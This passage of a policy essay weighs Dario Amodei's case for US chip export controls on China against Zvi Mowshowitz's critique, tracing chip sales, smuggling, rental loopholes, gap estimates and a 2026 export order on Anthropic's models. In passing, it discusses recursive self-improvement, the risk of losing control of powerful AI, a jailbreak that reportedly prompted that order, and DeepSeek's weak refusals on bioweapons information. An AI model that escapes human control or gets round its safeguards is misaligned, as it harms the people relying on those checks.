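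He also thought the controls had not been very successful and might have pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. Amodei denied this, but Mowshowitz could not easily do the same, since he had said that DeepSeek economized because it lacked chips. Mowshowitz would have to argue that DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips, which is plausible, since its techniques also work on larger clusters. Marcus is right that the controls would help Anthropic, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims carefully but doesn't make any of them false.

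Marcus called 2026 and 2027 "made up dates" and offered to bet Amodei $100,000 that AI smarter than almost all humans would not exist by the end of 2027. The bet would use criteria he had already worked out with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage supported the controls. In Mowshowitz's summary, Brundage thought they were more important than ever because superhuman AI was getting easier to build every month, so the United States would not have a monopoly on it for long.

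The essay also caused much discussion in China. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from Chinese engineers and investors, many of whom thought Amodei was partly right but small-minded. One told Amodei that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own brighter. The article prints a full rebuttal by an unnamed engineer, who agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's models were a predictable result of falling costs and good engineering, but argued that this was why the controls would fail. In the engineer's view, AI is less like nuclear weapons than like energy or cloud computing, where many countries build the infrastructure over time, and researchers everywhere learn from the same papers and open code.

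The engineer conceded that the controls would make good chips harder to get and delay some breakthroughs. Amodei promised only a temporary lead, so their disagreement is about whether a few years' delay matters. A delay matters if AI can help its owners build better AI fast enough to make the lead last. The engineer did not discuss how likely that was.

### What happened to the controls

The H20 ban that Amodei wanted took effect but lasted only three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and then assured Nvidia that it could resume them. Mowshowitz had taken the early talk of an H20 ban as a strong sign that the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule would survive, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May.

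In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, which makes it far more capable than the H20. Mowshowitz opposed the decision in a post titled "Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular".

A year later, Mark (2026), in a market-news blog article titled *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, reported that the administration had approved 579,868 H200s. The Pentagon had flagged two of the buyers for military ties. At Amodei's price of $20,000 a chip, the chips would be worth about $11.6 billion. He thought that amount would be hard to hide, but the buyers didn't need to hide it because they had the government's permission.

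US approval does not guarantee that AI chips reach China. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped shipping the approved chips there. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the news to Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

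The government's position had not changed, and days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported that Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

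Smuggling was larger than Amodei's "few tens of thousands of chips", though probably not large enough to refute him. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 ban. At that rate, a year's total would be about 200,000 chips at $20,000 each, or fewer if many were newer and more expensive. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the scandal around Huang, which involves the company Megaspeed, has revived the debate about whether the United States is doing enough.

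Amodei's argument also has a gap, because he considered whether China could buy, make or smuggle chips but not whether it could rent them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around an AI conference in China, found that Chinese developers still relied largely on foreign chips to train their most advanced models. These were Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which the developers used through partners abroad. The US government has since written a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting time on advanced Nvidia chips they can't legally buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explained.

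### Chinese chips and the distance between the countries

Amodei's prediction about Chinese chips has held up well so far. People Asia Society spoke to put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them "less than H100". But according to the minutes that Zhang described, Huawei's 950 SuperPod, a system that links many chips together, is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Both assessments can be true, since a system can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Huawei then has to produce more chips, though, and production capacity is the main constraint, according to the minutes.

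Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, gave a similar diagnosis, according to TechCentral. He said the main bottlenecks were software and production capacity, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. He still thought a Chinese company would very likely lead the world in AI within three to five years, and said China already had a significant advantage in electricity. Mowshowitz had warned in February 2025 that the United States would be "in deep trouble" if power replaced chips as the bottleneck.

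Estimates of China's distance from the best American models vary widely. In the essay, Amodei put V3 seven to ten months behind. The minutes from mid-2026 put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, while *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes an estimate of only "100 days" for China as a whole. These last two figures aren't directly comparable, because other Chinese companies may be ahead of DeepSeek. The people who give such estimates also have a stake in them. Liang was explaining to investors why he needed computing power, and Chinese companies gain customers by seeming close to the best models. If the minutes are accurate, DeepSeek has fallen further behind, as Amodei and Mowshowitz expected. If China as a whole is 100 days behind, the controls have not gained the United States much time.

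Liang's view of what holds DeepSeek back has also changed. In 2024 he said that money wasn't the problem. By mid-2026 DeepSeek had raised more than $7 billion in its first outside funding, but according to the minutes, spending all of it on computing still wouldn't pay for training a model as large as the biggest American ones. The reasons given in the minutes are lower Chinese investment and the restrictions on chips. This weakens Amodei's claim that only export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips, because a lack of capital might do so too.

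### The 2026–2027 forecast

American companies have been buying computing power on the scale Amodei expected. In October 2025, Anthropic alone announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. Companies have not yet built the AI he expected, which would do better than almost all people at "almost all things", but his forecast runs to the end of 2027. Current AI models do better than almost all people at some things, including advanced mathematics.

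Marcus could therefore still win or lose his bet. The date also matters for the controls, because Amodei's case is strongest if this kind of AI arrives while Huawei still can't produce enough good chips. Each additional year it takes to arrive gives China more time to build factories and makes it more likely that the controls will have delayed China during the wrong years.

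## Should the United States seek a lasting lead?

Amodei thought the United States should seek a lasting lead. He wanted a unipolar world, in which only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI, partly because he did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. He wrote that if the United States and China both had what he calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. That, together with its large industrial base, might give China a commanding lead in everything.

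Amodei gave little evidence for this prediction. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* pointed out that American companies also work on military AI. OpenAI had partnered with the defense company Anduril, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for US military contracts. Amodei claimed only that China could do more military AI work, so these examples don't refute him, but they make it less obvious which side would pull ahead. 404 Media also rejected the choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. It suggested first keeping American companies from militarizing the technology, though that would not restrain China, which was Amodei's concern.

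### How a temporary lead could last

Amodei thinks a lead might last because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones, which can then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. This could make a lead more valuable without making it longer. Suppose two countries improve their AI along the same path, with one six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable.

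A follower with fewer chips would also lose time, but it could steal the leader's models, copy published methods or train on the leader's output, as American companies accused DeepSeek of doing. Amodei did not explain how the leader would use its months of superiority to make the advantage permanent, and he wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last".

Mowshowitz more bluntly paraphrased Amodei as calling for America to race towards AGI and use recursive self-improvement to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Amodei doesn't use the terms "recursive self-improvement" or "decisive strategic advantage" himself.

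| Mowshowitz's paraphrase | What Amodei wrote | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies must have the best models | Their companies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail" | Accurate |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems | The same idea without the name |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The US and its allies "might take a commanding and long-lasting lead" | Close, but Amodei presents it as a possibility |
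| America should race forward | The US should enforce the chip controls and ban the H20 | Mostly added by Mowshowitz |

Mowshowitz admitted that Amodei had used "slightly different words". His paraphrase describes the mechanism fairly but overstates what Amodei said about the race, since Amodei predicted that American companies would spend more on training but didn't urge them to. The paraphrase also omits a footnote in which Amodei wrote that everyone should benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries, and that the goal was to prevent those countries "from gaining military dominance". The footnote makes Amodei's aim sound defensive. But if AI is powerful enough to give China military dominance, it could also give dominance to the only countries that have it, and Amodei's essay doesn't discuss what would limit them.

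### The charge of jingoism

Jingoism usually means aggressive nationalism, which is an unfair description of Amodei's motives. He objected to China's form of government, and told ChinaTalk a week later that his view would be "completely different" if China had taken a more liberal path. Mowshowitz was mainly worried about what such rhetoric would lead to and who was using it. He joked that he was two years old, and old enough to remember Anthropic saying it did not want to accelerate AI capabilities. He found the rhetoric "deeply disappointing" coming from Anthropic, although he conceded that Amodei had gone only a little further than in his earlier writings. He also praised the safety culture among Anthropic's engineers and the company's apparent decision to hold back a reasoning model.

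Mowshowitz quoted a complaint by Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI. Labenz counted 24 uses of the word "control" in Amodei's essay, always about export controls and never about the difficulty of controlling powerful AI. He also found no use of "safe", "safety" or "alignment". The correct count for "control" is 23, including the title and footnotes, but his other claims are right. A word count is weak evidence of what an author cares about, and an essay on chip policy need not cover everything. However, Amodei was recommending a future in which AI systems build smarter AI systems, and one of the main objections to that future is that people might not be able to keep control of those systems.

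Mowshowitz also questioned treating the United States and China as the relevant powers. A world with several powerful AIs could be multipolar, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each holding power. He did not think it obvious that governments would control the labs or that the labs would act together, and he thought a lab might end up controlling its government. If he is right, keeping chips from China could still leave several American companies racing one another.

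### Supporting the controls and opposing the race

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, before responding to it, Mowshowitz wrote that the United States was close to making "two equal and opposite deadly mistakes". The first was to panic, as it had over the missile gap, and rush to build AGI and then superintelligence before China, with no plausible plan for how people would stay alive and in control. The second was to surrender by lifting the export controls, and perhaps also by letting anyone download the most powerful American models. He thought supporters of this course had no plan for keeping people in control either.

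The missile gap comparison fits the panic over DeepSeek better than it fits Amodei's essay. Both panics rested on a mistaken belief that America had fallen behind, but Amodei did not share that belief. He wrote that claims about the threat to American leadership were greatly overstated, and he meant his cost analysis to calm people down. Still, like those who warned of a missile gap, he treated a rival's possible future superiority as a reason to seek superiority first.

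Mowshowitz could therefore support the controls because they slow Chinese developers without requiring American ones to hurry. But he also believed that an American buyer could use any chip that China didn't get, which would mean that the controls speed up American labs. That is a drawback for someone who fears the technology no matter who builds it. The controls still make sense on his view if AI development is easier to slow down with fewer leading developers, because fewer governments and companies have to agree.

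Mowshowitz also preferred to seek agreement with China. DeepSeek had signed a Chinese set of voluntary safety commitments, which he thought were largely symbolic but a very good sign that coordination was possible. Amodei was more skeptical. He told ChinaTalk that the two countries were in "a kind of Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above them to enforce a deal, and that he understood American delegations on AI safety had met with little Chinese interest. He still favored trying, and thought an agreement might make things 10% safer. He thought only very strong evidence that AI threatened civilization would persuade both countries to stop, and he told people who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task.

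### Amodei's reply: a lead buys time

Amodei answered the central objection in the same interview, when Jordan Schneider asked how someone who had warned about races had come to support export controls. He replied that a race is most dangerous when the two countries are level, because neither can afford to slow down. Opponents of American safety laws argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct". A lead would change this:

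- If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own AI safe and still be in front.
- A country can get ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected to need "some amount of acceleration", but every bit of it leaves less time for care. Export controls widen the gap without that cost.
- American companies could then slow down together, because one law can bind them all.

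Amodei admitted that the plan "may be futile". His goals were also more modest than in the essay, since he thought that a lead of more than two years was not feasible and that a plan to crush America's adversaries wouldn't work. He argued that the United States should use its lead to negotiate international rules from a position of strength. American companies could share the benefits by letting Chinese customers use their models over the internet for work such as drug development, while blocking military uses. This answers the charge of seeking domination better than the essay's footnote does, but it largely gives up the "durable advantage" that the essay presented as possible.

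Mowshowitz had not yet heard the interview when he wrote *AI #102*, so he did not respond to the argument there. He commented only on Amodei's report that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons. He joked that DeepSeek's safety plan seemed to be "lol we're DeepSeek", and mocked Twitter users who liked the model better because of this result.

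Several WeChat accounts published full translations of the interview, which Schneider had joked would not go viral in China. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected the reactions. One account agreed that AI safety was important but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another saw a double standard in criticizing DeepSeek's safety while inviting its engineers to work in America. An investment blogger concluded that Amodei put containing China above safety, and noticed that this subtly shifted the blame for unsafe American AI onto China. The blogger was wrong to say that Amodei saw acceleration as the only option, but the remark about blame is a good one, because if American companies can be careful only once China is far enough behind, they can use China's progress to excuse any lack of care.

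### Would the United States spend a lead on safety?

Amodei's plan depends on a long lead. In his essay he put DeepSeek-V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, so a six-month pause would have left the United States one to four months ahead. By mid-2026, estimates of the gap ranged from 100 days for China as a whole to 18 months for DeepSeek. The United States would fall behind soon after the halfway point of the pause if its lead were 100 days, but would still be a year ahead at the end if its lead were 18 months.

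Recursive self-improvement makes the pause harder to accept, because the faster AI research goes, the more capability a country gives up by stopping for six months. The leader would therefore give up the most by pausing when AI is improving fastest, which is probably also when caution matters most.

There is some evidence that close competition makes companies less careful. When R1 came out, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and Mowshowitz took this to mean the company would move faster and take fewer precautions. That supports Amodei's case. But a comfortable lead has not reliably produced caution. In September 2024, before V3 and R1 had shaken American confidence, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Mowshowitz regretted the missed chance in *AI #102*. He wrote that after the DeepSeek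 panic, politicians were instead considering a Senate bill under which downloading R1 might plausibly bring up to 20 years in prison.

*Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) contains a newer version of Amodei's argument. Schneider's guest Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the White House and the State Department, said that regulating AI at home is difficult and governments make mistakes, so the United States needs a big lead to take its time. He compared a government without one to a student who does all the homework the night before. But a government with time to spare may also put off the work. By McGuire's own account, the Trump administration had recognized the need for regulation about four months earlier and was still reactive and "fairly chaotic".

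None of this fully tests Amodei's argument, because the United States never had the two-year lead he wanted and has since approved sales of chips he would have banned. The kind of pause he described may well require a lead, but it clearly also requires someone to make the companies stop.

### Amodei and Mowshowitz in 2026

Mowshowitz and Amodei largely kept their positions. Later in February 2025, after Amodei was interviewed with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Mowshowitz wrote that he despised the talk of authoritarian countries winning. He gave Amodei and Hassabis credit for still speaking about existential risk. A year later, Mowshowitz was less satisfied. In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what was wrong with China having its own country of geniuses. Amodei answered that attack might prove easier than defense, that even a balance could be unstable,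 and that governments, especially China's, might use AI to oppress their own people. He wanted countries with "pro-human values", in Mowshowitz's summary, to negotiate the rules from a strong position.

Mowshowitz was sad that Amodei had chosen these arguments for the controls over better ones involving existential risk, though he understood the political reasons. He thought Amodei was "flinching" from the hardest questions. He also noticed that the two had talked about AI at length and said almost nothing about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Labenz had made the same complaint about the essay.

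Another of Amodei's answers fits poorly with the essay. He told Patel that he expected a few AI companies to keep competing, with no monopoly, and that he saw no key moment after which everything changes. Mowshowitz called this a bet against runaway effects, but the durable lead Amodei hopes for in the essay depends on such effects. If AI that builds better AI can make a country's lead permanent, it should be able to do the same for a company's, and if companies can keep catching up with one another, a country with enough chips probably can too. Mowshowitz thought a monopoly was possible because Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to build the next ones. He wrote that being six months behind used to mean being one generation behind, but now meant being three generations behind.

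Amodei estimated in that interview that AI was making Anthropic's work about 15–20% faster, up from 5% six months before. Mowshowitz did not believe the figure could be so low. He put the speedup in his own work at more than 500%, though he expected this to vary a lot between people. He also took Anthropic's refusal to let OpenAI use Claude as a sign that Anthropic thought the gain was large.

Even on Amodei's low estimate, AI was already helping to build better AI, as he had expected. If all of Anthropic's research went 20% faster and a Chinese rival stayed at the old pace, the rival would fall behind by a little over two months' worth of progress every year. But Chinese developers can use AI to write code too. The speedup also gives Mowshowitz reason to worry, because Amodei wanted a lead in order to have more time, yet Anthropic was moving faster.

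### A test of the two blocs

In June 2026 the US government placed an export control on Anthropic itself, covering AI models instead of chips. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access. Schneider reported that the cause was apparently a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the administration by phone.

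The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company turned both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

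The government made a leading lab withdraw its best model within hours just by sending a letter. This gives some support to Amodei's picture of national blocs, since a lab the government can control so easily is not an independent power. But the episode also supports Mowshowitz's doubt that the American side would act as one. McGuire described deep personal animosity between the administration and Anthropic, and wondered whether OpenAI or Google would have received such an order.

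The order treated allies no better than rivals. Amodei's unipolar world belongs to "the US and its allies", but the order kept Canadians from using the models for 18 days. Meanwhile, as McGuire complained, loopholes created by the administration still let the chips used to make such models go to China.
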